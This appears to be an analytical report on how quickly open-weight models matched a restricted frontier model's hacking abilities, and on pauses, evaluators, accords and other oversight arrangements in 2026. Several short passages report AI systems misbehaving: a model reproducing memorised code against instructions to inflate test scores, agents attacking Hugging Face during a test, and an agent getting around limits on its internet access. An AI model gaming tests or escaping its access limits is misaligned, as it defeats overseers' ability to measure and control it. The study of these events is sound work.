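The early version completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and the version that partners received completed it in six. The later version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that attack before. AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend, and that AISI could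 not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

The evidence on finding flaws is mixed. Across 21 large software makers and other notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

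The security company XBOW was more impressed, as Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6 in its tests. Epoch AI concludes that the main gains in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. A model that can build an exploit can use it to check that a suspected flaw is real, which saves staff time. Staff time is often scarcer than computing power.

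GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview's level in August 2026, earlier than the old trend would have suggested for an open-weight model. On that trend, a closed model would have reached this level in November 2026, seven months later than Mythos Preview did. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, so they would have followed between March and June 2027. If Mythos Preview was only three months ahead of the trend, the low end of Epoch's interval, they would have followed between November 2026 and February 2027.

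One reason may be that Z.ai did not need a new base model. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's base model and gave it more post-training, including practice on security tasks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Defenders who looked at the best open-weight model in June would have had little sign of how good the next one would be.

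### Whether open weights had reached the April level

GLM-5.3 came very close to Mythos Preview in tests of exploit building. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, while Mythos Preview had scored 57%. Z.ai's test setup may have inflated scores slightly, since CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4%.

In Anthropic's own comparison on the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). A difference of six could easily be chance. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about a rival's open model, but its counts agree with the rival's own scores.

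ExploitBench starts from known flaws, so it doesn't test whether the model could find a flaw or carry an attack through a whole network. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular caught GLM-5.3 reproducing code from memory after telling it not to. If the model also did this on tests built from published flaws, its scores would overstate its skill.

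GLM-5.3 seems to have been worse than Mythos Preview at completing whole attacks. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once each, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. If every scenario had the same number of runs, it succeeded in at most 23% of its runs. On a similar Irregular benchmark, Mythos Preview had completed 29% of its runs and Mythos 5, the stronger version from June, had completed 37%. This comparison is rough because the scenarios may have differed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in another set, which suggests that closed models had already moved well beyond Mythos Preview's April level.

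Two overall estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the leading models differ. The Straits Times reports that the American standards agency NIST, of which CAISI is part, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Four months before either the model's announcement or CAISI's assessment on 17 September is after 7 April, which would mean that GLM-5.3 had reached the April level. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, however, GLM-5.3 matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

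Barry's headline figure of six to seven months has no starting date, and how much time defenders had after Mythos Preview depends on that date. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement puts the start between mid-January and mid-February, well before Mythos Preview. Counting back instead from 16 October, when Epoch AI published the estimate, puts it between mid-March and mid-April, a period that includes Mythos Preview's date, 7 April.

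Counting from October fits the other tests better. GLM-5.2 had already matched February's closed models on AISI's separate tasks, and GLM-5.3 is much stronger. In one of Anthropic's private tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the leading Claude model in February, succeeded on none of them.

Even counting from October, the index probably puts GLM-5.3 just below Mythos Preview. If Epoch included restricted models and counted back as it does on its general index, the lag would be 6.3 months if GLM-5.3 fell short of Mythos Preview, starting the day before the announcement. If GLM-5.3 had equalled Mythos Preview, the lag would be about four months or less, because it would start no earlier than June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.

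The window therefore seems to have closed at different times for different skills. For building exploits from known flaws, it lasted 143 days, or 4.7 months. For whole attacks, it may have lasted just under seven months, until the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose early scores suggested that it might be stronger than GLM-5.3. If Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't match Mythos Preview on whole attacks, the window for those was still open in November.

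### How the forecasts turned out

In April, Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, asked outside security experts about the announcement. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook now at the security firm Corridor, said there were "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. The table compares his forecast with others from the following months.

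| Forecast | Date it implies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stamos, April: open-weight models catch up at finding flaws in about six months | October 2026 | Roughly right |
| Anthropic, April: such capabilities will spread before long | None | Right, but too vague to plan with |
| Anthropic, by July: many other companies have similar models in six to 12 months | October 2026 at the earliest | Too slow for the first companies, too early to judge for "many" |
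| Drew Dennison of Semgrep, July: no open-weight model is close at building exploits | None | Probably true at the time, out of date by the end of August |

Stamos's forecast is hard to grade exactly because he did not say which closed models or what kind of flaw he meant. For one common type of flaw, in which a website fails to check whether a user is allowed to see something, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had caught up by July. It scored 39% in a test by the security company Semgrep, while the best Claude model tested scored 37%. The score penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms.

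A broader test came in November from the Israeli firm A Security, which built new web applications with planted flaws so that no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Those results were about the same as the best of five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Both tests come from companies that sell security products, and neither compared the open-weight models with Mythos Preview. They support Stamos's six-month estimate for ordinary web flaws, but not for obscure flaws in operating systems and browsers.

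He also predicted that every ransomware gang would then be able to find and exploit flaws cheaply, without leaving traces for the police. GLM-5.3 has made that more feasible, but a model's test scores don't show how many gangs are doing it. In the week of Z.ai's announcement, researchers at the security firm Dream reported that someone had already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

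Anthropic's later forecast was less useful than it looks. If the six to 12 months ran from April, the earliest date was 7 October. On 29 September, Anthropic announced in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that similar models had arrived, but the weights had already been public for a month. A company that planned to finish its defences by 7 October would have been about 40 days late. One that relied on the IAPS projection of November "or sooner" and planned for November would have been even later.

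Dennison's statement went out of date fastest, although he was describing the present, not predicting. He said the important skill in Mythos was turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit, and that no open-weight model was close. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 within weeks. A security team that relied on a test of the best available open-weight model would have needed to repeat the test with every major release.

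### What Mozilla and others fixed

Mozilla gives the most detailed account of what a company did with early access. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down the April total.

| How Mozilla learned of the bug | Bugs fixed in April |
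|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Other internal work | 111 |
| Reports from outside | 41 |

About a third of the 111 bugs also came from Mythos Preview, so it accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Firefox has several layers of protection, so an attacker usually has to combine bugs, even high-severity ones, to take over a computer.

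Mozilla could work this quickly partly because it had begun before the announcement. After Anthropic sent it the first bugs in February, it built a system in which a model searches a chosen file, tests possible bugs and writes up what it finds. The system first used Claude Opus 4.6, and Mozilla later switched to Mythos Preview with little extra work. In the terms used earlier for time to spare, by the time the restricted model arrived, Mozilla had already noticed the problem and decided what to do.

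People did most of the remaining work. More than 100 contributed code, and others reviewed the fixes, tested them and managed the releases. An open-source project with two volunteers could receive an equally good list of flaws and take years to work through it. Mozilla itself points out that responding to a model's reports is slow and expensive, even though asking it to look for problems is cheap and easy.

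Fasano and colleagues report a much larger total for Glasswing, whose partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This total is weaker evidence of safety, because a flaw remains open to attack until someone fixes it and users install the fix. The number of flaws found is therefore an upper limit on the number the programme has closed.

Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. When it announced GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed 53 of them, about 2%. Developers usually keep a flaw secret until there is a fix, and some projects may have fixed theirs without announcing it, so more than 53 may have been fixed. Still, two weeks is a very short time to fix the rest before anyone could download the model and search for the same flaws.

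Whether this effort leaves software much safer depends partly on how many flaws remain. In Stamos's optimistic case, models have moved one step beyond human skill, and there is a huge but limited pool of flaws to clear. In his pessimistic case, every new model finds kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* takes the optimistic view, saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

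Two of Mozilla's observations support this view. The models did not get past some of the defences that Mozilla had built into Firefox's design in earlier years, and its logs show many failed attempts. Mythos Preview also found no new classes of flaw in Firefox, according to Epoch AI's summary of Mozilla's experience. But Mozilla also said that it had not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, and events in the autumn showed that finding them was only part of the problem.

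### The days between a fix and its delivery

When an open-source project fixes a flaw, the fix often appears in its public code before users receive an update. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap. An attacker can study the fix to find the flaw, then attack people who still have the old version. This used to take a lot of time and skill, so few attackers did it.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit took less than two days and cost about $1,000 in computing. A user only had to visit a web page for an attacker to read files from their computer. Anthropic had earlier shown that Mythos Preview could also turn recent fixes into exploits, but few people had access to that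 model.

The $1,000 excludes most of the study's cost. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on their Firefox research, which included building a realistic offline copy of the conditions an attacker would face. They spent about as much on Google Chrome, but GLM-5.3 never succeeded against Chrome. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder.

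Even with these limits, the result casts doubt on Mozilla's optimistic account. Mozilla had fixed far more bugs than usual that spring, but Firefox was still open to attack in the autumn. More fixes make the software safer once users have them, but until then each one can point attackers to a flaw.

Firefox and Chrome now both release updates every week, but this can still leave attackers enough time to exploit a flaw after its fix becomes public. If fixes enter the public code at random times and each goes out with the next weekly update, the average fix waits three and a half days, and about 70% wait longer than two days. An attacker who needs two days to build a working attack would therefore finish before most fixes were released. Real waits can be longer, because developers test many changes before release and users don't all update at once.

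Ament and colleagues suggest keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to the main release faster. Private fixes would give less protection if models get better at reading compiled programs. Anthropic has shown that Mythos Preview can work from Windows updates, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. Ament and colleagues did not test whether open-weight models can do the same, and they make no claim about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders overall.

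Preparing for a new model and patching a single flaw require different kinds of speed. The response window for models like Mythos Preview was months, which defenders could use to build search systems, hire people and change how they release software. Once an open-weight model has the skill, defenders have a few days to get each new fix installed. WannaCry succeeded 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. A browser maker's move to weekly releases does little for organisations that still take that long to install updates.

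### What the restriction achieved

By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave its partners 63 days before a version went on public sale and 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. At least one partner, Mozilla, used that time well, making 271 fixes. If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone in April, Mozilla could have found the same bugs, but attackers could have searched for them at the same time.

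It is harder to say how much less damage attackers did as a result. The public release of GPT-5.5 doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview. Some people pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that its release had not led to a catastrophe, but it was clearly weaker at building exploits than the version Anthropic had restricted.

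The restriction may also have slowed other developers by making Mythos Preview hard to distil. If the model had been on public sale in April, Z.ai might have had better training material than the answers Anthropic says Z.ai took from Claude Opus 4.6, and might have finished sooner. Nobody has measured this effect. At most, the dates show that the restriction did not stop an open developer from coming close within five months.

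The caution also made work harder for some defenders. Those outside Glasswing had to use weaker models to search their own code. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on public American models blocked their requests. Glasswing also left one private company with knowledge of unfixed flaws in much of the world's software, which made that company's systems a more attractive target for thieves.

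Most organisations had no part in Glasswing and don't write the software they depend on, so they could benefit only after a supplier fixed a flaw and they installed the update. Suppose a supplier with early access took 60 days to find and fix a flaw in equipment for power stations, and an electricity company installed updates every 90 days. The company could get the fix as late as 150 days after 7 April, a week after GLM-5.3's weights came out. It would have got the fix sooner if the supplier had been given earlier access, or if it had installed updates more often, which it could have done without access to any AI model.

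## What does faster spread mean for coordinating oversight?

Recent AI laws take one to seven years from proposal to effect, while open-weight models match a new capability in about four to ten months. Oversight can keep up only if rules exist before the capability does, or if companies and governments have arrangements that work within months. Several such arrangements began in the autumn of 2026. Most depend on American companies volunteering, and they barely cover the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models.

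### How long laws and treaties take

| Measure | First proposed | Takes effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | March 1970 | 137 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, original date | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 |
| The same duties after the 2026 delay | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 |
| The same duties for AI built into regulated products, after the delay | April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 |
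| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| Illinois's audits of AI developers | – | 2028 | at least 13, counted only from December 2026 |

The treaty's time is counted from Ireland's first proposal at the United Nations. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The law that postponed them took eight months and came into force six days before the original deadline.

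In the 22 months that New York needs, open-weight developers could catch up with between two and five successive frontier models, each four to ten months after the last. The subject of a law can also change while lawmakers are writing it. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI law had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations, and they took effect in August 2025.

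The comparison is a little unfair to legislatures, because part of the delay is deliberate. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and more than half of the 22 months comes after that, to give companies time to prepare. A legislature that was worried enough could cut that preparation time.

Presidents can act faster than legislatures. By early June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump had signed an order creating a government review of frontier models before release. But Fortune (2026) describes the review as a voluntary collaboration with American companies. A later president could also cancel it as easily as Trump cancelled an earlier president's review.

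### The pacing problem

When a technology changes faster than the institutions meant to govern it, scholars of technology law call the mismatch the pacing problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes a version of it in the detection of secret nuclear programmes. The tools that help a country hide such a programme improve steadily because companies develop them for ordinary customers, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. For example, inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991, and the International Atomic Energy Agency approved stronger inspection powers in 1997.

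Their model subtracts the ability to detect from the ability to evade detection, with detection starting at 50 points and evasion at 20. They assume that evasion follows an S-shaped curve, but a simpler example with steady growth shows the problem. If evasion gains ten points a year, and detection gains 20 points only after a crisis in the fifth year, evasion catches up after three years and leads for the next two. The upgrade then only brings detection level again. The scores are abstract, so the model can't be used to predict when this might happen, but it shows why an institution that waits for a crisis can spend years behind even if it then responds well.

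Allison and Herzog add that agencies are slow both to regulate the new technology and to use it themselves. A promising detection program may go unused for years while officials check it and governments argue over sovereignty. The problem is worse in AI because private companies set the pace. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that a laboratory's decision to release a model can change global security before any government has designed a rule for it.

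### Rules written before the capability exists

A general rule avoids part of the pacing problem because its slow stages are over before the new capability arrives. California's law was already in force when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so its duties applied without a new law about hacking models. The RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whatever kind of model causes it. Such a rule removes most of the time needed to decide on a response, but people still need time to notice a problem and carry out the response.

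General rules still have to define whom they cover, and those definitions go out of date. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimate, Kimi K2.5 would fall below that threshold despite matching Grok 4. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. California puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, nearly five times what Z.ai earned in 2025. As training gets cheaper, fixed thresholds like these miss a growing number of capable models each year. A threshold based on tested ability would last longer, but it would require someone to test the models.

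Companies can also comply with the wording of a general rule but not its purpose. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that any law could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game. He complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate one for its real decisions.

### How many holders have to agree

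If no law is ready, the developers who have a capability might agree among themselves on how to handle it. The more of them there are, the harder this gets. If each of n holders keeps the agreement with probability p, and their decisions are independent, then:

probability that all keep it = p^n

If each holder independently has a 90% chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 73% with three holders and 35% with ten. For ten holders to have a 90% chance of all keeping it, each would have to be about 99% reliable.

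However, developers watch one another and react to the same news, so their decisions aren't independent. The table shows how much this could matter if each holder still has a 10% chance of breaking the agreement.

| Holders | Independent | All break together or not at all | Never more than one breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

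Holders might all break the agreement at once if they react to the same event, such as a strong model from a company outside it. In that case, adding members doesn't make a breach more likely. The last column covers the case where a holder gains most by breaking the agreement while everyone else keeps it. The holders' individual chances of a breach then add up, and with ten holders somebody always breaks it. Real agreements probably fall between these two cases, and the range for ten holders is so wide that p^n is only a rough guide.

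The number of developers with a given capability also grows during negotiations. In August 2025, only OpenAI had a model at 150 points on the ECI. Three companies did six months later, and eight did by late May 2026. If each company had an independent 0.9 chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them would keep it fell from 0.90 to 0.43 in under ten months. Two of the eight models had open weights, and once those weights were public, no agreement among developers could have controlled access to that level of capability.

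The effect of a breach also depends on what the holders agreed to. A promise not to publish weights fails completely when one company breaks it, while a promise to slow down can survive a breach by a company that is far behind, at least until that company catches up.

### A lead as room to pause

A developer that is two months ahead can stop for about two months before its nearest rival draws level. It can also slow down instead of stopping. If its lead is L months and it continues at a fraction s of the rival's speed, the lead lasts:

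L ÷ (1 − s) months

If a developer slows to half speed, a two-month lead lasts four months. In that time the developer makes two months' worth of progress, so its next capabilities arrive two months late, just as if it had stopped until its lead ran out. The total delay possible before rivals catch up is always L, the length of the lead. Slowing down instead of stopping only spreads that delay over a longer period.

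Developers can delay longer if they cooperate, because their nearest competitor is then further behind. The second developer has usually followed the first by about ten weeks, so a leading company acting alone can delay for about that long without losing its lead. If all the American developers slowed down together, their nearest rivals would be Chinese companies six to eight months behind, so they could delay for that long.

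Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants more time than that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. By this arithmetic, American companies couldn't delay by even one year without China catching up, unless China also slowed or its lag grew. Amodei wants to lengthen the lag through chip controls, better protection against theft and limits on distillation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

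The arithmetic could be too pessimistic. It assumes that followers keep their speed when the leader stops, but followers learn from the leader's models and might slow down with nothing new to copy. It could also be too optimistic, because a company knows about its rivals' released models but not the ones they are still testing, so a developer that believes it is ten weeks ahead may have no lead.

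Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy fits this logic. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and under the new version it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic has had the best model on the ECI for between two weeks and three months at a time. If "significant" means more than a few weeks, the company would rarely have a large enough lead for the pause to apply.

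### The pauses and calls to slow down in 2026

Developers paused some training in 2026, but briefly and mostly after their own accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

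Two weeks is a fifth of the usual ten-week lead, so these pauses show that a company can stop briefly and keep most of its lead. They don't show that it would stop for as long as safety required. OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. It paused all other training, testing and use with software tools for its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards, and gave up a release planned for October. That is stronger evidence of restraint because OpenAI set no end date.

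In June, before any of these events, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules. Anthropic also said that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one, according to Fudan University's summary of Anthropic's report.

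By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist.

Amodei's September essay laid out the idea in three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, developers in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with China. He noted that some coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so a joint slowdown might need an exemption.

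Altman agreed and promised to match the first step. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would help limit misuse, because people outside the company would get the capability later, but it wouldn't slow a race between the companies.

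The governments were much less willing. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

The companies didn't visibly slow down either. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's finding that benchmark progress in the past year matched that of the two years to October 2025. Most of the past year came before Amodei's essay, so the finding doesn't prove that he ignored his own advice. But if all developers speed up like this, a given gap in ability amounts to half as many months, and every company has half as much time to pause.

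In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still called an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In the US, such laws would have to pass Congress, so the wait in the table above applies to them too.

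### Does a close race make restraint harder?

The best-known argument that it does comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The probability of disaster is then one minus the winner's safety level.

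A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how skilled the others are, and the best team leads the next by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − d, and that is also roughly the payoff it can expect. By letting the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower holds back as long as s is no greater than d/e, so the leader chooses:

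safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If e is 0.5, a team that leads by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8 and has a 20% chance of disaster, while a team that leads by 0.1 chooses 0.2 and has an 80% chance. Adding teams raises the chance of disaster by shrinking the lead. If skills are random and spread evenly over a range as wide as e, the average chance of disaster with n teams is n/(n + 1), which is 67% for two teams and 91% for ten.

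In the model, the danger also tends to rise as teams learn more about their own and one another's abilities. Publishing exactly how close rivals are could therefore do harm, even though responders need that information to plan.

But the model describes a single race with one outright winner, in which teams can't make agreements or react to a rival that cuts corners. In practice, companies release AI models every few months and can respond to each other. The opposite argument, that near-parity makes mutual restraint easier, is based on this ability to respond.

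Suppose two companies each gain 3 a month if both hold back and 1 if both race. A company that secretly races while the other holds back gains 5 a month until the other finds out, and then both race for good. Each month, there is an 80% chance that the contest continues. Holding back is the better choice if 0.8^k is at least 0.5, where k is the number of months before the cheating is discovered. The cheating must therefore be discovered within three months, since 0.8^3 is about 0.51 and 0.8^4 is about 0.41.

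Parity matters here because the punishment, a rival starting to race again, works only if the rival is close enough to be a threat. A company with a year's lead has little to fear from it. Parity also matters because a company that is far behind has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it behind, which was roughly the Global Times' complaint.

Nuclear history offers some support for the idea that rivals are more likely to agree on limits when their capabilities are similar. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The two countries agreed on their first limits on missile numbers in 1972, after the Soviet arsenal had grown to a similar size. But by then each could also count the other's missile silos from space, so parity may not fully explain the agreement.

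The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a close race is dangerous when developers can't see what the others are doing but can support restraint when they find out quickly. With leads of about ten weeks, an inspection system that took a year to find a breach would be nearly useless. Information about a rival's caution also helps more than information about its progress.

### Arrangements that can work within months

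The table shows how far the main arrangements had come in November and early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Time from announcement | State | Reach over open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American review before release | in place since June | voluntary, 30 days | reportedly none so far |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | 33 days to begin | six METR staff at work | none unless a developer volunteers |
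| White House accord | 93 days to the first deadline | auditors due by 31 December | some American companies |
| US–China incident channel | not open after 48 days | in development on 12 November | only through the two governments |

Another quick option is a threshold agreed beforehand. A company states which test result will trigger which precaution, so that it doesn't have to decide under pressure. The weak point is deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. A second developer usually catches up sooner than that, so a threshold needs someone who can decide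 within weeks whether a model has crossed it.

### Testing before release

The June order shows how fear of losing a lead can shorten a review. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model, and the signed version gives it 30, according to PPC Land. Trump had put off signing the earlier version because he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

If a company with a ten-week lead waited alone, a 30-day review would use up less than half of that lead, and a 90-day review would use up all of it. If every American developer waited equally long, none would lose ground to another, and even 90 days would take only about half of their lead over China. The longer review was therefore practical only if everyone took part, which is hard to ensure with a voluntary scheme.

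The review leaves out open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is a serious gap because developers can't reverse an open release. The same article reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking and biology tasks that could have harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model.

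Outside testers can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission, as the British and American government institutes did with Kimi K3. But the results come after the release, when they can help defenders but can't stop the spread. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights suggests a possible compromise, in which testers get an open model early enough to report before the public can download it. So far, this depends on whether the developer is willing to do this.

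### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators were the fastest of these arrangements to start. Amodei promised them on 12 September, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says SecureBio and Accenture are also working as evaluators.

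Evaluators of this kind could supply the quick detection that mutual restraint needs, because they can see training runs months before a release. How well this works depends on what they can see and tell others. For example, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR says it could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

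Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said the study predates the embedded evaluators and is separate from them.

His reason is fair, because publishing the methods would shorten everyone else's catch-up lag, and with it the time to respond. But a rival considering whether to slow down has to trust a summary it can't verify. The same evaluators could work inside several companies and compare the companies without passing on secrets. However, thezvi argues that companies are already giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, to protect their intellectual property.

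Open-weight developers have no technical reason to refuse embedded evaluators. Publishing a model's weights reveals little about how the developer trained it or what it plans to train next. But Amodei's and Altman's commitments apply only to Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither company publishes the leading open models.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, six American companies signed an accord with Trump on the safety of their most advanced models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

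The companies met government officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Each will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a board committee will aim to meet by then to review compliance. If the companies keep to these dates, the accord will have gone from signature to working controls in about four months, which is faster than any of the laws and about as long as the shortest open-weight lags.

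The accord is quick partly because it leaves hard questions open. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it calls for independent auditors without saying who qualifies or what counts as independent. One company could hire a strict auditor and another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both would comply. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would profit from stricter standards, but the gap she describes is real. An accord meant to reassure rivals about one another won't do so if each company picks its own auditor.

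The accord's six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Some of them publish open weights, but Amazon, whose Ergo was the strongest American open-weight model in early December, didn't sign, and neither did Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The accord therefore covers most of the companies that reach a new capability first, but almost none of those that later release it in open-weight models.

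### Washington and Beijing

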